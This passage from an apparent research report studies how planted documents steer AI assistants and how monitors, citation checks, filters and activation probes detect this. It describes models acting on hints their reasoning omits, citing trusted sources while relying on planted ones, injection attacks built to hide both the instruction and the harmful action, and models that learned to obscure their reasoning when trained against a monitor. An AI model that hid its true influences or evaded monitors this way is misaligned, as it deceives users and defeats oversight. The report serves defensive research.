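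GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, scored lower overall as a monitor, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.74. But seeing the chain of thought raised its AUROC by 0.020 to 0.027 under all four conditions, including both kinds of tool return. Perhaps the weaker monitor needed the reasoning to find what the stronger one could infer from the answer alone. If so, a company that uses a weaker monitor to save money has more reason to give it the chain of thought.

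Both monitors tended to do worse where unverbalized adoption was higher. Across 32 combinations of model and condition, the correlation between monitor performance and unverbalized adoption was −0.54 for GPT-5.6-Luna and −0.78 for GPT-4o-mini, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. One exception was GPT-5.6-Luna's lowest AUROC, 0.59, which was for OLMo 3.1-32B with summaries in tool returns. That model seldom followed such cues and so had little unverbalized adoption. The correlation doesn't prove that omitting the cue from the reasoning caused the poor detection, because the strength of a cue may affect both. Still, a defender can't rely on a monitor to catch influences that a model's stated reasons leave out.

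The labels behind these scores were imperfect. Some answers labeled as tailored would have taken the preferred side by chance, and no monitor could tell them apart from the rest, which lowers the AUROC. Other transcripts contained no preference at all, so they were easy to classify as harmless, and including them raises the AUROC.

### Telling the monitor what to look for

A monitor can miss the influence of a piece of text even when it is told which text to suspect. Duzan and Stickland described to a GPT-5 monitor the irrelevant detail they had added to each task, and asked whether that detail had played a role. When the detail was a casual aside, the monitor detected its influence in only 16% of the everyday choices that changed. In a test with exam questions, the detail was a pattern in where the correct options appeared in worked examples. The monitor caught its influence in 75% of changed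 answers from Grok 3 Mini, but in an average of 5% from the other six models. When models chose a software library for a coding task, it caught the influence in 93% of changed choices.

The monitor agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 120 cases. This suggests that most of its misses came from omissions in the reasoning (or, for the Claude models, in its summary) rather than from misreading.

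Developers can make detection worse without meaning to. Duzan and Stickland added instructions a developer might use against bias, such as telling the model to base its analysis on practical factors like price and timing instead of background details. For everyday choices, the detection rate fell from 16% to 5%, while the models changed their decisions almost as often as before. Similar instructions lowered detection from 57% to 25% when models rated essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing, and from 93% to 57% in the coding tasks. Part of the drop came from chains of thought that discussed the detail and then dismissed it, a kind of denial that Betley and colleagues found in their betting experiment.

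A purchasing department could easily add such a line, telling its assistant to consider only price, reliability and delivery time. The assistant's reasons would then look cleaner, but document 8 might influence its choice as much as before. Whoever runs the monitor should therefore remeasure its detection rate after each change to the developer's instructions.

### When only the answer is visible

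An outside auditor or a customer may not have access to the model's chain of thought, so their monitor would have to work without it. Dziemian and colleagues described a public competition in March 2026 that shows how well a planted instruction can stay hidden under those conditions. Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

In most scenarios, an attempt had to pass two checks. A program verified that the model had carried out the harmful action. A judge model then scored the visible answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included whether the answer concealed both the planted instruction and the action. The attempt passed only if every score was above 7.

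The two checks also give a rough idea of how often an answer reveals an attack. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action, its answer also passed the second check in about 53% of cases, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. In the remaining cases the answer revealed the attack or failed another criterion, so a monitor that reads only answers would have had something to find in many of them. Answers may reveal ordinary attacks more often than these figures suggest, because participants read each answer before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging and had good reason to hold back obvious failures.

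Most of the models ran without thinking and the judge read no reasoning, so the competition covers only the models' answers. It doesn't show how many attacks a monitor of the chain of thought would have caught. Dziemian and colleagues raise this as an open question and hope to test such monitoring in a later round, ideally with both raw reasoning and the summaries vendors provide.

The harmful actions are also easier for a defender to catch than a steered recommendation. Marking an urgent email as read is a tool call, so it appears in the system's log even if the answer doesn't mention it. But when document 8 changes the recommendation from Birch to Cedar, the log shows only an ordinary search.

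The organisers said they would try to update the competition every quarter. More recent figures come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes to Gray Swan, the competition's host. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for one attempt and for up to 15:

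| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark. For planted web pages, the figures for 15 attempts are more useful, because an outsider can publish 15 pages. Neither column measures how a model responds to false evidence that contains no instruction.

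The last row also matters for monitoring, because GPT-5.6-Luna was the stronger monitor in Gema and colleagues' experiment. A monitor is usually a language model, and it reads the planted text along with the rest of the transcript. In the competition, the organisers removed that text before the judge read the transcript. A company can't do the same, since it doesn't know which text an outsider planted. The benchmark measures whether a model carries out harmful actions, so its rates may not apply to a model that only assigns scores. A company should still test its monitor on transcripts that contain hostile text.

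### When the reasoning is worth reading

Despite the results so far, a monitor may still benefit from reading the chain of thought. METR's view is that complicated behaviour shows up there, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason: a model can perform only a limited number of successive steps before it has to write down an intermediate result.

There is good evidence that a monitor reading the transcript can catch complicated behaviour. Duzan and Stickland cite an experiment by Emmons and colleagues (2025), in which silent influence disappeared entirely once a model needed several steps of arithmetic to act on it. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that reading models' reasoning was better than watching their actions alone for catching models that exploit flaws in how a program scores their work. But when the researchers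 trained a model against the monitor, it learned to obscure its reasoning, which is a strong argument against using a monitor's scores as a training target.

The largest set of tests is in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues published at OpenAI in December 2025. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of what a model does. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of their tests and describes the three types they belong to:

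- *Intervention* tests ask whether the monitor can identify an outside influence on the response.
- *Process* tests ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps that solved the task, such as the theorems a model applied to a mathematics problem.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response.

Detecting document 8 is an intervention problem. A good result on process tests would give the buyer little reassurance, because the purchasing assistant can list every step of its price comparison and still not mention the document.

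Duzan and Stickland report that Guan and colleagues found leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, with overall scores of about 0.7 to 0.8. The score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases it lets through. On the same measure, monitoring for Duzan and Stickland's casual asides scored 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for exam questions and 0.81 for coding. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote a high overall score for a model whose reasoning reveals almost nothing about a passing remark.

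Models also differ in how many steps a task must involve before they have to write their reasoning down. In Duzan and Stickland's test with chains of linked facts, six links were enough to make most models reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15. If this trend continues, more capable models will be able to act on more complicated planted text without writing anything about it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes several levels of necessity instead of dividing tasks into those that require written reasoning and those that don't. It also points out that earlier studies have often used harmless substitutes for the behaviour people worry about.

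*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a sequence of five conditions and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. One condition is that a chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning. When several indicators look bad, the earliest in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. This helps diagnose a poorly performing monitor, because even a better monitor can't find an influence that never appears in the text.

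Monitorability can change from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That caution seems right, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control over reasoning with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of test. Training can also improve monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that focuses on a model's least informative chains of thought and improved monitors' predictions on three safety benchmarks.

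On this evidence, a company that has the chain of thought should give it to the monitor along with the answer. It helps the monitor catch instructions to conceal something and influences that take several steps to act on. It often won't help the monitor catch a one-line claim like the one in document 8, so a low score is weak evidence that no steering took place.

### Rare cases and false alarms

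Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if steering is rare. Suppose that an outsider has steered one answer in 1,000, and that a monitor flags 70% of steered answers and 10% of clean ones (all figures in this part are invented unless they come from a named study). For 100,000 answers, the result is:

| | Steered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 9,990 | 10,060 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 89,910 | 89,940 |
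| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 70 of the 10,060 alarms are true, or about one in 144. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are steered, $t$ the share of steered answers that the monitor flags and $f$ the share of clean answers that it flags, then:

$$P(\text{steered} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here, the chance that a flagged transcript was steered is 0.0007/0.1006, or about 0.7%. That is about seven times the chance before the flag, but steering is still very unlikely. A pass lowers the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,000.

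The monitor in this example is also better than the ones Gema and colleagues tested. If the scores of steered and clean answers follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.72 that flags 10% of clean answers catches only about 32% of steered ones. Of the 10,022 alarms, 32 would then be true.

Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct but misses more steered answers. If a stricter threshold flags 30% of steered answers and 0.5% of clean ones, the monitor raises about 530 alarms, of which 30, or one in 18, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct while the monitor still catches 70% of steered answers, it could flag only 0.07% of clean ones. A company that automatically blocked every flagged answer would need a false-alarm rate close to that, because at 10% it would withhold almost 10,000 clean answers to stop 70 steered ones.

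The AUROC is of limited use for choosing a threshold because it averages performance over all thresholds. A team that can examine only 500 of 100,000 answers needs to know how many of the 500 highest-scoring answers were steered. A buyer should ask the vendor for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that the buyer's staff has time to review.

A company can also raise the share of true alarms by monitoring answers that are more likely to be steered, such as those the assistant gave after reading a page that anyone can edit. If one in 20 of those answers is steered, the original monitor flags 130 out of every 1,000, and 35 of those alarms (27%) are true.

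A weak monitor is more useful for choosing which cases to check than for deciding them. If a company can rerun 10,060 tasks without the suspect documents, a random selection would include about ten steered answers, while the 10,060 the monitor flagged include 70. Suppose the reruns then confirm 90% of the steered answers and wrongly mark 1% of the clean ones as steered. That leaves 63 true findings and about 100 false ones, few enough for people to read.

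This works best if the more resource-intensive check has different weaknesses from the monitor. A second model that reads the same clean-looking rationale will probably miss the same cases and be misled by the same coincidences. A rerun compares conclusions, so it can confirm steering even when the rationale shows no sign of it.

Following up on flagged answers won't find the 30 steered answers that the monitor passed. Checking a random sample of passed answers isn't practical either, because the team would have to examine about 3,000 to expect to find one steered answer. To estimate how much the monitor misses, the team can instead mix transcripts from its own tests in with the others the monitor reads. In those tests, the team planted the text and used paired runs to measure how far the text moved the conclusion.

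## Checking whether the cited sources were the ones used

Automated citation checks usually test whether the cited document supports the sentence, not whether the model relied on that document. For example, *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draft an answer with citations, uses a classifier to judge whether the cited passages imply each statement, and discards every statement that fails.

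The purchasing assistant's Cedar recommendation would pass this check because its citations are all correct. The check compares each sentence only with the documents cited for it, and these never include document 8.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Readers can't tell whether the document influenced the statement just by reading the answer and its sources.

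Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have drawn it from its training and then attached a supporting document, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. The reader gets the same text in both cases. Some systems post-rationalize by design, writing the answer first and searching for supporting sources afterwards.

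The definition has two testable consequences. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence on Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, by copying short phrases from its answers into other documents. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document came from an unrelated question, and 57% of the time if the model had considered the document relevant but not cited it.

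### The test repeated with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this test in September on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered questions from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation. The researchers copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, left the supporting passage in place, and ran the question again.

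In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then took four words from that answer and added them to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, which otherwise mentioned neither Ledger nor the film.

The original study did not measure how often a model would cite the passage without the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan added this control and subtracted its rate from the rate with the words. In their main test the control rate is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original input, for which the model had not cited that passage. The control mattered more when they altered a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in the answer in 100% of cases without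 the copied words and in 79% to 90% with them, so the words did not make citation more frequent.

The main test gave these results for the four sets of questions:

| Dataset | Source of the passages | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

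Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That rate fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate for the three Wikipedia sets together is closer to one in eight. The figure measures how often copying four words into another passage moves the citation there. This is not quite the share of unfaithful citations, because a citation that doesn't move may still be post-rationalized. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the moves may not be signs of unfaithfulness. The altered passage does contain the copied words, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction.

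They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None of the three cited measurably more faithfully than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from it by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, all within the range of chance. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, though only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was clearly more than chance. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The agents also had to work from fixed passages instead of searching for themselves, as they had been trained to do. Still, the result is unsurprising, because their training did not penalize citing the wrong passage.

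### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this changed its tendency to start a citation.

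The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. When the document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asked for the capital of Uganda, early layers of the model marked "Uganda" as a name that appeared in both. Swapping the model's activity at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs could restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question had the same wording in both runs. The activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences, though one would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there.

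van Dort and Heuss suggest that the decision to cite may run alongside the production of the answer instead of following from it. One of their interventions supports this. When they amplified the parts of the model involved in citing, it added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and the correctness of its answers hardly changed. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. Most of the work also used one document at a time, and all of it used one small model.

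A page's formatting can also affect how often it is cited. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved searches by an agent running on GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs of pages that appeared to support the same fact. They replayed each search with one page of the pair rewritten either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer, on top of an average of 2.7. It was unclear whether the structure also made the agent more likely to cite the page at all. The study did not measure how much the agent relied on each page, but both versions contained the same facts, so a page's share of the citations is a poor measure of how much its content contributed.

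### Whether naming a source means depending on it

Legal reasoning is a stricter test, because the law a model names is supposed to decide the verdict. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (October 2026), Sadhu, Arora and Seth told seven open models to name the authority behind each verdict, and the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of responses. The researchers then kept the facts of each case but replaced the authority with an unrelated one, such as the ban on torture in place of the right to private life. The verdict changed in 30% to 77% of human-rights and US Supreme Court cases and in 43% to 50% of contract cases. When the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with a placeholder, the models chose a different legal holding in 0% to 22% of cases.

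An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a model ignored the law, since the same facts can breach both provisions or neither. In the precedent task, the text around the name stayed, and the model may have been able to answer from that alone. In one set of human-rights cases, a control that only reworded the question changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts, while substituting the authority changed 31% to 59%. So if removing a source changes a fifth of a model's answers, the model may just be sensitive to small changes in its input.

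It would be easier to have the model name only the sources its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told models to end each answer with a line stating what information they had relied on. The researchers then asked again four times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the answer it suggested when it was present, and at most once in the four repeats without it.

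Eleven leading models did poorly at reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers. Nine of them credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its crediting a suggestion was weak evidence that the suggestion had mattered.

Training on the results of such removal tests raised the average of Qwen3-8B's accuracy on influential and on uninfluential suggestions from 0.49, about chance, to 0.86. But training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting other kinds of information, so a model trained to credit its user may not credit a planted web page.

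### A planted document behind a respectable citation

If citations don't reliably show which sources influenced an answer, a planted document can determine the answer while the model cites a trusted one. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) demonstrated one form of this by giving a model three sources, one of them controlled by a simulated attacker. The other two still contained the evidence for the correct answer. Depending on the planted text, a small model gave the attacker's wrong answer and cited a trusted source in 6 to 21 of 100 questions. When Guo removed the sources one at a time, the planted source was the main influence in only 2 to 8 of the 100. Some other models cited a trusted source for the wrong answer far more often, but the figures checked for causation come from the small model.

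In these cases the trusted source contained no evidence for the wrong answer, so a support check could still work. A strict check let through only 4 of 31 such citations. But it also raised false alarms on 29 of 49 citations in answers produced without an attack, often because the sentence only named its source and made no claim to check.

The Cedar recommendation is harder to catch because the cited documents support everything the answer cites them for. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this form of steering with an attacker's document, but two findings suggest it is possible. Planted documents can change a model's conclusion, and a model's citations often don't show what its answer depended on.

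Planted context can steer a recommendation even when the citations are faithful. The assistant may have taken the delivery times from the two quotations, which would make that citation faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition. But the definition applies to single statements, and the choice of Cedar over Birch is a separate statement that may have no citation. A tester therefore has to find out both where each sentence came from and what decided the recommendation.

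### Changing the documents and running the task again

The tester saves the question and all the retrieved documents, and then runs the task many times for each of these changes:

1. Remove a cited document, or alter the fact it was cited for, and see whether the sentence survives. If it does, the model had another source for it, possibly its own training.
2. Move the cited document to a different place in the order. If the citation switches to whichever document takes its place, it wasn't following the content.
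3. Remove each document that the model retrieved but didn't cite, one at a time, and see whether the recommendation changes.

For some documents, changing a fact tells you more than removing the whole document. Without Cedar's quotation, for example, the assistant has no price for Cedar and may not recommend it, but that doesn't show that the delivery time was the deciding factor. The table gives invented results for the purchasing assistant, with 100 runs per row.

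| Change | Cited in the answer? | Does the cited sentence survive? | Runs that recommend Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70 |
| Documents 2 and 3: delivery times made equal | Yes | No | 61 |
| Document 6 (durability test) removed | Yes | No | 67 |
| Document 1 (Alder's quotation) removed | No | – | 71 |
| Document 4 (delivery records) removed | No | – | 76 |
| Document 5 (certification register) removed | No | – | 69 |
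| Document 7 (purchasing policy) removed | No | – | 88 |
| Document 8 (buyer's guide) removed | No | – | 10 |

With 100 runs per row, differences of less than about 13 points could be due to chance. Each cited sentence disappears when its evidence is removed, so the assistant did take both from the documents it cited. But neither removal clearly affects the recommendation, while removing document 8 almost eliminates it.

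Document 7 also influences the choice without being cited, but this is legitimate because it is the buyer's own policy of putting price first. It makes the assistant less likely to choose Cedar. Document 8 is suspicious because an outsider could have written it and it pushes the assistant towards the more expensive supplier.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) sorts documents in a similar way, by whether the answer cites them and whether removing them changes the output. In its worked example, a small model correctly answered that two film directors had the same nationality and cited exactly the right two documents. Removing one of these had little effect on the paper's score, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output noticeably. However, the score mostly counts changed words, and it averaged 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost every removal changed most of the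 text. A test for steering should compare the conclusions, because a model can reword an answer completely and still recommend the same supplier.

Citation checks also need repeated runs. When Selvam and Ghosh reran their agent on identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed. If a citation disappears in a single rerun with changed documents, that is therefore weak evidence that the change caused it.

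Guo automated part of this procedure by flagging answers whose cited source was not the most influential one. On the small model, this caught 33% to 77% of the wrong answers that cited a trusted source, with false alarms on 6% to 15% of the other answers with citations. On two models whose ordinary citations often didn't match the most influential source, the check either caught nothing useful or raised false alarms in 28% to 45% of cases. Before relying on this check, a company should run it on answers produced from documents it trusts, to see how often it flags the model's ordinary citations.

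## Detecting planted text from its wording or from the model's internal activity

A filter can check the text the model receives for signs of planting, and a detector can check the model's internal activations as it runs. Both take less computation than rerunning the task without each document, because they need only the original run, and neither uses the model's stated reasons.

### What a rule-based filter counts as an injection

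Many filters learn from examples and return a score without an explanation. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a language model written rules and has it explain each decision.

The filter works in two stages. First, a small open model processes the user's task, the outside text and the assistant's response. The filter keeps the three stretches of outside text that received the most attention (the weights that set how strongly a model draws on each earlier token). Each stretch is about 210 tokens long, so an instruction buried in a long document reaches the second stage without most of the surrounding text. A monitor model then reads these stretches with the task, the response and ten rules. It writes a short justification, then answers no, or answers yes and quotes the injected words.

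Under the rules, text counts as an injection if it tries to take control away from the user's task, override the developer's instructions, extract secrets, misuse tools or add extra tasks. Text that poses as a system message, sends the user to another site or demands attention for a particular piece of information also counts. For assistants with tools, further rules exempt instructions that the task requires or that come from a source the user named. If the user asks for a summary of Alice's email, for example, instructions in that email don't count. The exemption is sensible, but it also covers instructions that an outsider has planted in a source the user named.

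Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded and how well the assistant worked without an attack, but they don't report the share of injections their filter detects or the share of harmless texts it flags. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, email and similar applications, the filter cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 22% to at most 1%, so it stopped roughly 95% or more of the attacks that would have worked. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. This suggests few harmful false alarms, although the figure doesn't include false alarms on tasks the assistant would have failed anyway.

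Results for other filters in the same comparison show why a buyer needs both numbers. In a task summarising long government reports, planted instructions succeeded 86% of the time without a filter, 86% with Meta's PromptGuard and 6% with AgentWatcher. The DataSentinel filter stopped every attack on a passage-finding task, but the model's score on clean texts fell from 1.00 to 0.08.

One of AgentWatcher's false alarms came from a test in which the user wanted to buy a pencil set. An email in the user's mailbox asked for a replacement light bulb and gave the sender's account name and password. The monitor classified the email as an injection, but the benchmark's designers had meant it as a harmless request. Wang and colleagues point out that such cases are hard to classify without knowing whether the source is trustworthy.

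The filter needs no access to the assistant's internals, because a separate open model can calculate the attention weights. But each check takes 8.2 seconds on a data-centre processor, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions, such as running commands or using passwords. The purchasing assistant only searches and writes a recommendation, so its answers would go unchecked unless the company added them to the actions it checks.

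### Text that contains no command

AgentWatcher's rules are almost entirely about instructions, which Tran and colleagues distinguish from misleading evidence. Its tests included orders to promote a product, so a page instructing the assistant to recommend Cedar would be within its scope. Document 8 would give the filter little to recognise because it contains no instruction, is relevant to the user's task, and makes a claim that an honest tester could have made about Birch. The ordinary opinions and irrelevant product reviews that changed models' choices in Zheng and colleagues' experiments would be just as hard for the filter to recognise.

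A rule against promotional claims could also exclude text the assistant needs, since Alder's quotation promotes a product and the trade magazine ranks suppliers. No rule about wording can establish whether the 7% figure is true.

General-purpose models do not reliably detect planted evidence. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked four models to detect poisoned material in sets of five retrieved texts. Half of the sets included two planted texts. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, but the larger Qwen2.5-14B had 0.63 to 0.73, and Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B were close to chance.

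Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models may place more trust in retrieved text. But the two weakest models probably flagged almost every set as poisoned, which is evidence against this. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 0.68 to 0.70, close to the 0.67 a model would get by flagging every set. A model that flagged none would get 0.

Some defences built for poisoned documents have a similar problem. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) measured the false-alarm rate of one of them, TrustRAG, when nobody had planted anything. It was 20.5% on one set of questions and 47.2% on another.

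### Training a detector on the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. These may differ when the model relies on planted text, even if nothing in the wording looks suspicious. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, trained a detector on this idea:

1. They planted false texts in document collections and put questions to a RAG system. They kept runs in which the model read accurate texts and answered correctly, and runs in which it read planted texts and gave the attacker's answer.
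2. For each run, they recorded the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model began its answer. They did this at every layer and put the numbers on a common scale.
3. They trained a second, smaller network on groups of three runs, two of the same kind and one of the other. The network learned to turn activations into points, with runs of the same kind close together and runs of different kinds far apart.
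4. To classify a new answer, they found the nearest of 100 labelled examples and gave the answer the same label.

If $a$ and $p$ are the two runs of the same kind, $n$ is the other one and $D$ is the distance between their points, the training minimises:

$$L = \max\left(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + m,\ 0\right)$$

The loss is zero once the odd run is farther away than the matching one by at least the margin $m$.

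In the main tests, the detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of clean ones. It took about 0.002 seconds per answer and still caught at least 97% when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama 2, is now old. If an outsider has steered one answer in 1,000, a detector that catches 98% of steered answers and flags 1% of clean ones would raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

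The method requires access to the model's activations, which a company running an open model has but a customer of a commercial model usually doesn't. The selected poisoned runs all ended in wrong answers and the clean runs in correct ones, so the detector may have partly learned to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A choice between valve suppliers may have no single correct answer. Tan and colleagues tested planted texts from three attack methods, but not whether a detector trained on one method catches another. They also didn't examine the models' stated reasons.

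When Ren and colleagues ran RevPRAG on questions that require facts from several documents, its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. Their poisoned cases included failed attacks, which made the test harder in one respect, because RevPRAG had been designed to detect successful ones.

Their own detector, D-SCAN, measures how the model distributes its attention over the documents. Attention was fairly even in clean runs but concentrated on the planted texts in poisoned runs. D-SCAN reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 with ten answers per question, and 0.80 to 0.88 with one. The clean questions required evidence from several documents, which may have made detection easier. A single honest document that settles a question might also attract most of the attention. All the planted texts came from one attack method, so these results don't show how well D-SCAN detects others.

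D-SCAN can detect planted text even when the text leaves the answer unchanged. This helps in finding attacks, but a flag does not prove that the model was steered. Ren and colleagues also found that the model they studied was more confident and more consistent in its poisoned answers than in its clean ones. Ten identical recommendations, or high confidence, are therefore not good evidence that the assistant is safe.

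### What a detector may learn instead

The best recent test of such detectors on larger models and unfamiliar applications concerns planted instructions. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They note that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

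In the usual test, the probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. But a classifier with no access to the model reached 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers, such as the length of the latest tool return and the number of messages so far. In the usual data, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, so a probe can score well without detecting the injections themselves.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with two versions of the same conversation, one without the injection and one with harmless text in its place. They then trained new probes on data that included the first two kinds of harmless case in the table. The figures are medians over the six models at the default threshold.

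| Share flagged | Usual training, familiar applications | New training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | New training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

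The new training data removed most of the false alarms, but it also made the probes miss more attacks. As the last row shows, the improved probes missed 42% of plain-text attacks in applications absent from the training data. The two kinds of probe differed less at a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal tool returns in the training applications. In new applications, the improved probes then caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the assistant, and the usual ones caught 80%.

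A classifier that read only the words of the latest tool return distinguished attacks from clean conversations at least as well as the probe, which read the model's activations. When Kale and Vishwanath set the classifier's threshold on the new application's normal traffic, it caught 87% of successful attacks there, compared with 74% for the probe. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the classifier caught only 38%, while the probe caught 82%. Probes add little computation because they reuse calculations the model makes anyway, but a company should still compare them with a plain text filter on its own data.

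Other studies have also found that detectors do worse on unfamiliar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier probes that scored above 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words. It also cites classifiers whose AUROC fell by 8 to 16 points on unseen datasets. None of these studies tested a claim like the one in document 8, which would be new to a detector trained on commands. Kale and Vishwanath also labelled cases by whether the assistant had just read an injection, not by whether it followed the injection or what reasons it gave.

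### Cases in which the chain of thought is clean

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested detectors on chains of thought that never mention the influence. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They labelled a model's reasoning *motivated* if it chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, and *aligned* if it chose that option both times. They then used keywords to remove every chain of thought that mentioned the hint.

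This closely matches the problem of covert steering. Aligned and motivated answers both agree with the hint and give other reasons, and the detector has to identify which answers depended on it. A probe on the activations at the end of the chain of thought did this better than GPT-5-nano, even though GPT-5-nano had the entire transcript and information about how the researchers had inserted the hint. The probe's advantage was clear for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B but smaller for Llama-3.1-8B.

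Before the model wrote anything, a probe of its internal activity could partly predict which cases would be motivated, separating them from all others with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. A company could use such a score to choose which tasks to rerun, but it is too weak to show whether a particular case is motivated.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, a probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the chain of thought. In the middle, its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, but near the end it was 95%, even though the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Probes could also recover the hint when the model had rejected it, so finding planted information in the activations does not show that it changed the conclusion.

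These results are the best evidence here that internal activity can reveal an influence when the model's stated reasons show no sign of it. But GPT-5-nano is a small monitor, and a stronger one might have done better. The hints were in the prompt, and each pointed directly to one of a few options. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the method works for other tasks and subtler influences.

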